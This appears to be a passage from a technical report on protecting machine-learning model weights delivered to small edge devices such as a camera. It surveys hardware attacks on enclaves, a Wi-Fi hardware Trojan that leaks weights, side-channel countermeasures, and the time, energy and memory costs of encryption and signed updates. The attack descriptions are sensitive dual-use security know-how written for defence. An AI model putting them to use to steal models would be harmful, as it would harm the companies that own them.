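Two attacks from autumn 2025 broke server enclaves by placing a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot. One of them, Battering RAM, redirects protected memory addresses to locations the attacker controls. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it defeats Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP on systems with DDR4 memory. The interposer costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where researchers developed it.

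The TEE.fail attack works on the newer DDR5 memory. The attackers record encrypted data and build a dictionary that matches it to the original values, which works for data with few possible values (Intel, *TEE.fail*, 2025). The attack also requires control of the operating system's kernel (Schneier, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025). The researchers used it to extract attestation keys, which let an attacker pass off an unprotected computer as a genuine enclave. A company that accepted the forged attestation and released its model key would be sending the key to the thief.

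Intel and AMD both consider these physical attacks out of scope for their enclaves, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation. The attacks matter for model delivery if a company relies on an enclave in an edge server to re-encrypt models. Such a server may be easier to reach in a roadside cabinet or a customer's building than in a locked data centre.

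Neither attack transfers directly to the camera. Microcontrollers usually keep their working memory inside the chip, so there is no memory module to intercept. Phones and small Linux boards normally have memory soldered to the board or stacked on the processor, which makes an interposer much harder to fit. But TrustZone leaves that memory unencrypted, so an attacker who tapped the bus could read the weights without a dictionary.

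### A chip that transmits its own model

A dishonest chip supplier could steal the model without touching the camera after it is sold. In *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025) designed a hidden circuit, or hardware Trojan, that copies weights from the chip's memory into its ordinary Wi-Fi transmissions. The supplier would have to add it during design or manufacture. Encrypted delivery offers no protection, because the circuit reads the weights after decryption.

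Every Wi-Fi frame starts with a fixed pattern that helps the receiver synchronise. The circuit leaks one byte per frame by slightly weakening some of eight radio frequencies in that pattern, each of which carries one bit. The pattern is not encrypted. An attacker within Wi-Fi range can read the hidden bytes with a modified receiver, and the normal receiver's error rate does not rise.

At a high transmission rate with full-sized frames, the circuit leaks about 3,105 bytes a second.

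| Model | Size | Time to leak once |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, 8-bit | 61 KB | 20 seconds |
| LeNet-5, 32-bit | 247 KB | 79 seconds |
| YOLO11n object detector | 10.5 MB | 56 minutes |
| Gesture-recognition network | 17.0 MB | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 21.9 MB | 1 hour 58 minutes |

The 500 KB classifier would take under three minutes at this rate, but only if the camera transmitted continuously. A camera streaming video at 2 megabits a second sends about 167 full-sized frames a second and would need 50 minutes. A sensor that sends ten frames an hour would need about 5.7 years for the same file and just over eight months for the smallest model in the table.

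Radio errors also affect the copy. With a strong signal, one transmission was enough for every model. With a weaker signal, every model except the 8-bit LeNet-5 lost much of its accuracy. The attacker then had to receive a model up to nine times and take the most frequent value of each bit. For MobileNetV3-Large, that would take almost 18 hours.

Barbaza and colleagues tested the radio link on real hardware, but their prototype had no AI accelerator and received the weights from outside. They calculated the times in the table from the data rate. The experiment is good evidence that the hidden channel works, but nobody has shown it in a finished AI chip. The attacker must also already know the model's structure, because the circuit sends only weights.

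### Masking, shuffling and fault detection

Masking splits each secret value into random parts. A chip could store the weight 28 as 113 and −85 for one calculation, and as −40 and 68 for the next. It multiplies the input by each part separately and adds the results, so measuring one part reveals nothing about the weight. Functions such as ReLU are harder to split, but the protection must also cover them and every memory transfer.

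*Toward Secure AI at the Edge* cites masked neural-network circuits with 4.7 to 5.4 times the area-delay (circuit size multiplied by running time) of unprotected ones. These figures apply to custom circuits and do not predict how much masking would slow software on an existing microcontroller.

Shuffling adds less overhead. The device performs the multiplications in a random order, so the attacker does not know which weight produced which part of a trace. With nine multiplications, a simple correlation attack needs roughly 9² = 81 times as many traces, so recording that took one day would take almost three months.

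But choosing the order also leaks information. The Oak Ridge paper cites two studies, including *BlackJack*, that recovered the order from side-channel traces, so the device must also protect its random-number generator and shuffling code.

*BarraCUDA* suggests a smaller change. Networks often add a constant, called a bias, to each total at the end. If the device starts from the bias instead of zero, the attacker has to guess the bias and the first weight together, which raises the possibilities from 2<sup>16</sup> to 2<sup>32</sup> for 16-bit models. The 8-bit software the paper tested could not do this because it stored the bias in a different format.

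Some chips have glitch detectors, but these can fail. Askeland, Nikova and Nikov (2023) examined three published detector designs and demonstrated four clock-glitching attacks that still caused faults. A device can also erase its keys when it detects tampering. This protects the model but lets an attacker disable the device by setting off the detector, which could be dangerous in a heart monitor.

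### One camera and the rest of the fleet

Most of these attacks require possession of a device, specialist skills and days of work. A thief has little reason to attempt one if the same model is available unencrypted from an app, a gateway or a flash chip. Laboratory attacks become attractive when the company has closed the easier routes and the model is valuable enough to justify the effort.

Cost is also less of a deterrent when the attacker needs to succeed only once. They can buy several cameras, destroy some while practising, and publish the model, or a shared content key, from the first one they break successfully. If each camera has its own wrapping key, the company can at least shut cameras it knows are compromised out of future updates.

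## What the defences cost on small devices

Every defence uses time, energy or memory, and a battery-powered camera has little of each to spare. Some work, such as downloading and decrypting the model, happens once per update, while other work is repeated each time the model classifies a picture. Decrypting the 500 KB classifier takes far fewer resources than receiving it by radio or writing it to flash memory. The manufacturer also pays for suitable chips, key management and engineering work.

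### Decrypting the file

A chip without special circuits for a cipher has to decrypt in software. The VECODI prototype gives a rough speed for this on a real microcontroller. Its set-up time rose from 19 to 77 ms as the encrypted layers grew from 5 to 39 KB, and its processor runs at 110 MHz (110,000 cycles per millisecond). Each extra kilobyte therefore took about

(77 − 19) ÷ (39 − 5) × 110,000 ≈ 188,000 cycles,

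or 188 cycles per byte. This includes any other set-up work that depends on the size of the encrypted part, so the cipher's own speed may differ somewhat. At that rate the classifier needs 94 million cycles, which is 0.85 seconds on VECODI's processor.

AES hardware is much faster. *An Energy-Efficient Reconfigurable DTLS Cryptographic Engine for Securing Internet-of-Things Applications* (2019) describes a security chip whose smallest AES-128 circuit takes 336 cycles for each 16-byte block. The classifier has 31,250 blocks, so it would need 10.5 million cycles. Computing the AES-GCM tag adds at most 128 cycles per block, or 4 million for the whole classifier. Nayan and colleagues decrypted a 1 MB model with AES in only 0.02 seconds on a Pixel 6 phone.

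Ascon is a newer cipher that NIST published in 2025 as its standard for small devices. It repeatedly scrambles a 320-bit block with simple operations such as XOR and rotation. *YAVIN* (2026), a design for encrypting data inside memory chips, uses Ascon partly because the cipher has built-in detection of altered data, whereas AES needs a mode such as GCM for that. On a programmable chip, Ascon used 0.86 nanojoules per bit, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on the Implementations, Attacks, and Countermeasures* (2023). At that rate, the classifier's 4 million bits would take 3.4 millijoules (mJ), plus the energy the chip uses even when idle.

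Ascon is also quick in software. *Review of the NIST Light-weight Cryptography Finalists* (2023) reports a test on an 84 MHz microcontroller in which Ascon-128 was on average 1.61 times as fast as ChaCha20, a common cipher. The test messages were only 16 and 128 bytes long, so the result applies better to sensor readings than to model files.

Circuit designers can often make encryption faster by using a larger circuit. *SensorGuard-RV* (2026) compares seven Ascon circuits for encrypting four-byte readings. The chosen circuit takes 15 cycles and 1,677 logic blocks, while the smallest takes 27 cycles and 1,061 blocks. The two have almost the same estimated power (168 and 166 milliwatts), so the larger circuit uses about 44 per cent less energy per reading because it finishes sooner.

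None of these tests compares Ascon with AES on the same microcontroller. The choice between them matters little for a model that arrives every few months, since even slow software decrypts it in a second or two.

### Connecting and checking signatures

The cost of a TLS 1.3 handshake comes mainly from public-key operations. If the camera uses the common P-256 elliptic curve, it has to generate a temporary key pair, compute the shared secret and check at least two signatures, one on the handshake and one on the server's certificate. Banegas and colleagues timed P-256 signatures on the nRF52840, a 64 MHz microcontroller with a built-in radio. Signing took 294 ms and checking took 313 ms. Each of the first two steps needs about as much calculation as signing, so the handshake would take roughly

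2 × 294 + 2 × 313 = 1,214 ms.

This is an estimate from separate operations, not a measured handshake, and it excludes the time messages spend on the network. It suggests that TLS is slow but possible on such a chip. *OTA-TinyML* provides direct evidence, since it fetched six types of model over HTTPS, which uses TLS, and ran them on seven microcontroller boards.

The camera also has to check the signature on each update. The table shows what Banegas and colleagues measured on the nRF52840 for two current signature methods and three designed to resist quantum computers.

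| Method (software library or version) | Time to check | Program size | Working memory | Signature size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 (C25519) | 1,953 ms | 5.1 KB | 1.3 KB | 64 bytes |
| Ed25519 (Monocypher) | 40 ms | 13.9 KB | 1.9 KB | 64 bytes |
| ECDSA P-256 (Tinycrypt) | 313 ms | 6.5 KB | 1.0 KB | 64 bytes |
| Falcon | 15 ms | 57.6 KB | 4.7 KB | 666 bytes |
| Dilithium (dynamic) | 53 ms | 11.7 KB | 36.1 KB | 2,420 bytes |
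| LMS | 123 ms | 12.9 KB | 1.6 KB | 4,756 bytes |

The choice of library can matter more than the choice of method. Monocypher checks an Ed25519 signature almost 50 times as fast as C25519 but uses 9 KB more flash. Speed also affects security. Zandberg, Schleiser and colleagues (2019), in *Secure Firmware Updates for Constrained IoT Devices Using Open Standards*, warn that an attacker can drain a device's battery by repeatedly sending manifests with false signatures, because the device has to check each one.

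Quantum-resistant signatures add little to a large update. Even LMS would make the 500 KB download less than 1 per cent longer. Falcon's 57.6 KB program includes code for creating signatures, which a camera never does. Without that code, Falcon took only 11.1 KB on another board.

An LMS key can produce only a limited number of signatures. The researchers used the smallest setting, a tree of height 5, which allows 2<sup>5</sup> = 32. A company that sent monthly updates would run out in under three years, so it would need a taller tree, which makes each signature slightly longer.

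### Room for a second copy

Secure updates take up memory even before the model arrives. Huckelberry and colleagues report about 55 KB for the network stack, SUIT and cryptography in RIOT-ML, which can replace a model without replacing the firmware. Banegas and colleagues measured 52.5 KB of flash and 16.3 KB of working memory for a complete RIOT firmware with signed SUIT updates.

Storing the model is a bigger problem. If the camera saves the encrypted file before decrypting it, it needs 1,000,000 bytes to hold both copies. With 52,500 bytes of firmware, the total is 1,052,500 bytes, slightly more than the nRF52840's 1,048,576 bytes of flash, even before counting the camera's own program. *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues, 2025) describes flash of under 1 MB as common on such devices and 2 MB as rare.

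Decrypting into working memory does not help, because the nRF52840 has only 256 KB. The manufacturer has three practical options:

- **Decrypt during the download.** The camera decrypts each piece as it arrives and stores only the result. It still needs a second space if it is to keep the old model until it has checked the new one.
- **Add a separate flash chip.** The camera can keep the encrypted file there fairly safely, because anyone who reads the chip gets only ciphertext. The decrypted copy stays inside the processor chip.
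- **Overwrite the old model.** This needs the least memory, but a failed update leaves the camera without a working classifier.

Saving both copies also doubles the writes to storage. *Intelligence at the Extreme Edge* (2022) warns that constant writes eventually wear out a microcontroller's storage. A few updates a year would do little harm, but a device that retrained its model every hour might wear out its storage.

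### Radio and flash energy

In Zandberg and colleagues' prototype, the network transfer took 60 per cent of the update time and the signature check took 38 per cent. The firmware was only about 35 KB, though, and its signature library was slow. Checking a signature takes the same time whatever the file size, so the check would take a much smaller share of the update time for a 500 KB model.

*Energy-aware Incremental OTA Update for Flash-based Batteryless IoT Devices* (Wei, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) gives energy figures for a device with an MSP430F5529 microcontroller and a Bluetooth LE 5 radio. The figures come from two earlier studies.

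| Operation | Energy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer one byte by radio | 0.251 µJ | 9.361 µs |
| Erase one flash segment | 137.2 µJ | 27 ms |
| Write one flash segment | 78.8 µJ | 16 ms |

A 56,210-byte model filled 110 segments in the test, so each segment holds 512 bytes. Erasing and writing a segment takes 216 µJ, or 0.42 µJ per byte, which is more energy than receiving the data takes.

Software decryption uses less energy than either the radio or the flash. At 188 cycles per byte and 64 MHz, decryption on the nRF52840 would use 0.06 µJ per byte, about a quarter of the radio's energy and a seventh of the flash's. This estimate assumes, without a measurement, that the processor draws 20 milliwatts while it works.

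A company can save far more energy by sending only what has changed. Wei and colleagues tested this on an update to the same model's weights. Sending the whole model meant transferring 60,137 bytes, including packet headers, and writing 110 segments, while their method needed 11,108 bytes and 19 segments. Based on the energy values above, energy use falls from 38.9 to 6.9 mJ. The method saves little if retraining has altered most of the weights. The company can encrypt the changes in the same way as a complete model.

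### Devices without a battery

Some sensors run on energy from light or radio waves and shut down when that energy runs out. Losing power during an update can leave a mix of the old and new models. Raghuwanshi, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks*, discuss checkpoints, which record progress in permanent memory, and bootloaders that can recover from a failed update. But writing a checkpoint to flash can use more energy than it saves. In the 2024 experiments by Wei and colleagues, a checkpoint took up to 216 µJ, while resending a lost packet took 65.6 µJ, so they had the server track progress instead.

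In *AERO*, Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026) updated LeNet-5, a small image classifier, on a microcontroller whose memory takes fewer resources to write than flash. The program was 50,632 bytes, but the update that replaced the classifier's last layer was only 292 bytes. AERO schedules the change around the device's other tasks so that one classification never mixes old and new code. It made no errors in the tests. An older method, which applied updates immediately, failed often, including 98.3 per cent of the time in one test on a heart-rate monitor.

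The researchers simulated these updates using measured task energies and real solar power records. They assumed that the packets had already arrived and did not encrypt them, so the results show that a model can survive power cuts but do not measure the overhead of secure delivery. The capacitor sizes allow an indirect comparison, because the researchers gave each program a capacitor just large enough for its most demanding task. LeNet-5 needed 10 millifarads, and a program that performs AES needed 0.2 millifarads. If both capacitors charge to the same voltage, the most demanding task in AES needs about a fiftieth of the energy of the most demanding task in LeNet-5.

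### A budget for one update

The following budget covers one update of the 500 KB classifier on an nRF52840 over Bluetooth LE 5. The inputs are:

- **Radio:** the values from the 2024 study by Wei and colleagues. Packet headers added 7 per cent to the model in their test, so the camera receives 535,000 bytes.
- **Signature:** 40 ms, from the Monocypher measurement by Banegas and colleagues.
- **Decryption:** 188 cycles per byte, from VECODI, at the 64 MHz that Zandberg and colleagues give for this chip.
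- **Hash:** the same again, a rough allowance for checking the decrypted file.
- **Flash:** the MSP430F5529 values, for 977 segments of 512 bytes.
- **Processor power:** 20 milliwatts, as assumed above.

| Step | Calculation | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download | 535,000 × 9.361 µs; × 0.251 µJ | 5.0 s | 0.134 J |
| Check the signature | 0.04 s × 0.02 W | 0.04 s | 0.001 J |
| Decrypt | 500,000 × 188 ÷ 64,000,000; × 0.02 W | 1.5 s | 0.029 J |
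| Check the hash | As for decryption | 1.5 s | 0.029 J |
| Store | 977 × 43 ms; × 216 µJ | 42.0 s | 0.211 J |
| **Total** | | **50 s** | **0.40 J** |

Decryption accounts for about 7 per cent of the update's energy use and 3 per cent of its time. A 3-volt, 225-milliampere-hour coin battery holds about 2,400 joules, so the entire update would use less than 0.02 per cent of the battery's energy.

The budget combines measurements from several chips, so the totals are approximate. The flash time is the least certain, because other chips erase memory in larger sections and may be much faster. On a slower connection, decryption would take up an even smaller share of the total. Banegas and colleagues estimate that sending 50 KB takes 30 to 60 seconds over IEEE 802.15.4, the low-power radio standard that Zigbee uses. At that speed the classifier would take 5 to 10 minutes to arrive.

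Design choices around the encryption can slow an update more than decryption does. Saving the encrypted file to flash first would add another 42 seconds and 0.21 J. Using the slower Ed25519 library would add 1.9 seconds, more than the 1.5 seconds that decryption takes. An AES circuit like the one described earlier would cut decryption to about 0.2 seconds but make the whole update less than 3 per cent faster.

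### Costs at every inference

If the camera keeps a decrypted copy, it classifies pictures as quickly as before. Decrypting the model for each picture would protect it better in storage but can use a lot of energy. *Intermittent Inference with Nonuniformly Compressed Multi-Exit Neural Network* (2020) reports energy use of 1.5 mJ per million operations on an MSP432 microcontroller. A network that took up 580 KB before compression needed 1.62 million operations, or 2.4 mJ, per picture. Decrypting 500 KB each time would use 29 mJ, about 12 times as much as the inference.

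Decryption time as a share of running time depends on how often a network reuses its weights. VECODI's classifier is only 76 KB but takes more than a second to process an input. Decrypting all of it for each input would take about 130 ms, or 11 per cent of the running time. VECODI instead decrypts it once per session.

Enclaves add little overhead to each inference when the model fits in the enclave's memory, as the VECODI and Ghent and Aalto prototypes showed. Methods that disguise the weights during the calculation, such as Amulet, or hide the chip's power use, such as masking, add more.

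### What happened when researchers reran the defences

Published overhead figures usually come from the people who designed the defence. Nayan and colleagues tried to check these figures independently for their 2024 survey. They reproduced 16 of the 25 defences they list and could not reproduce two, and the other seven had no public code. They counted a project as a failure if two graduate students could not obtain the reported results within a week.

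According to the survey, research projects may perform worse on real models than their papers report. In the reruns it describes in detail, however, the main problem was that the software did not work with real models at all. ShadowNet, which splits a model between an enclave and a graphics processor, worked with the three models from its own paper. But preparing each model took five manual steps, and the researchers could not test the ones they had collected from apps. Two defences against copying by queries, Prediction Poison and Adaptive Misinformation, also worked on the original test models and reduced their accuracy by less than 1 per cent, but both produced errors when the researchers loaded other models. This is evidence that the defences are hard to use in products, but it does not show how much their performance would fall.

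Nayan and colleagues also measured energy use before and after applying three defences.

| Defence | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES encryption | ResNet-18 | 0.41 J | 3.28 J |
| Adaptive Misinformation | LeNet | 0.77 J | 29.24 J |
| Prediction Poison | LeNet | 0.42 J | 33.47 J |

AES used about a tenth as much energy as the other two, even though ResNet-18 is a far larger network than LeNet. The researchers measured energy use with Intel PCM, a tool for Intel processors, so the figures do not apply to phones or microcontrollers. They also do not state how many images or queries each figure covers, so readers cannot calculate the energy per inference. They could not measure ShadowNet's energy use because they did not have the device it requires.

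### Why homomorphic encryption is out of reach

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and get an encrypted answer without decrypting them. In principle, a camera could run a model it could not read. Nayan and colleagues consider this far from practical because of the extra computation.

Memory alone rules it out for most microcontrollers. A common setting with 128-bit security represents each encrypted message as two polynomials with 8,192 coefficients of up to 218 bits. One message then takes

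2 × 8,192 × 218 ÷ 8 ≈ 446,000 bytes,

which is more than the nRF52840's entire working memory. A single message can hold thousands of numbers, so the overhead per number is smaller than it looks. But each multiplication uses up some of the 218 bits, and a network with many layers needs larger settings.

It also suits the camera poorly because the output is encrypted, and someone has to decrypt it before the camera can raise an alarm. If the camera holds the key, an owner who extracts it can decrypt the model too. If a server holds the key, the camera needs a connection for every picture and loses the main advantages of running the model locally.

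### Costs to the manufacturer

Small increases in memory use can raise the price of every device. Zandberg and colleagues note that microcontroller memory sizes are usually powers of two, so a program slightly too large for one chip needs the next size up. Their basic sensor program took 43 KB of flash. Adding support for updates over a standard internet connection, with space for both the old and new firmware, raised this to 103 KB, so the product needed a 128 KB chip instead of a 64 KB one. An enclave can restrict the choice of chip further, since many microcontrollers lack TrustZone.

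Someone also has to build and maintain the software. In *Secure Firmware Update OTA*, Arcilla and Schmidt (2024) added AES encryption to RIOT's SUIT updates, but they ran RIOT on an ordinary computer and left key exchange and physical devices for future work. A manufacturer that started from this prototype would still have to install a key in each camera, record which key belongs to which device and plan for replacing a leaked one. These tasks continue for as long as the cameras are in use, whereas decrypting an update takes each camera about a second.

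The table compares the main defences for a small device. The enclave and obfuscation figures come from the experiments described in earlier sections. Those experiments used different hardware, so the figures give only a rough idea of scale.

| Defence | Attacker it stops | Memory | Delay or other running cost | Hardware needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.3 | Eavesdropper on the connection, but not an intruder where it ends | Part of the 55 KB for RIOT-ML's network and security software, or more | About 1.2 s per connection (estimate) | Ordinary microcontroller |
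| Payload encryption | Network attacker, including one on a gateway | Up to 500 KB for a second copy | About 1.5 s per update in software | Protected storage for the key |
| Signature check | Anyone sending a false model, but not a thief | 5 to 14 KB of program | 0.04 to 2 s per update | Ordinary microcontroller |
| VECODI | Attacker who controls the ordinary software or reads the flash | 64 KB of secure memory on the test board | 77 ms per session and 0.07% per inference | Microcontroller with TrustZone |
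| Ghent and Aalto enclave | Attacker who controls the ordinary software | Secure memory for the whole model | 5.6% per inference, after a conversion that nearly doubles the time | Larger processor with TrustZone and key fuses |
| ArrowCloak | Nobody who has the public model and knows the 2026 attacks | Secret numbers in the enclave | Enclave does 0.2% of the protected layers' arithmetic | Enclave |
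| Amulet | Attacker who reads ordinary memory, though no targeted attack has tested it | Model 1.3 to 3 times as large | 2.8 to 4.8 times the running time | Enclave and graphics processor |
| VeilNN | About half of adversarial examples made on another device, but not copying | A separate variant for each device | 3.3% lower accuracy | No enclave |
| Masking | Attacker who measures power use | Larger circuits | 4.7 to 5.4 times the circuit size multiplied by running time | Custom circuit |
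| Homomorphic encryption | Device-holding attacker, if the key is elsewhere | 446 KB for one encrypted message | Too slow for practical use | Far more than a microcontroller |
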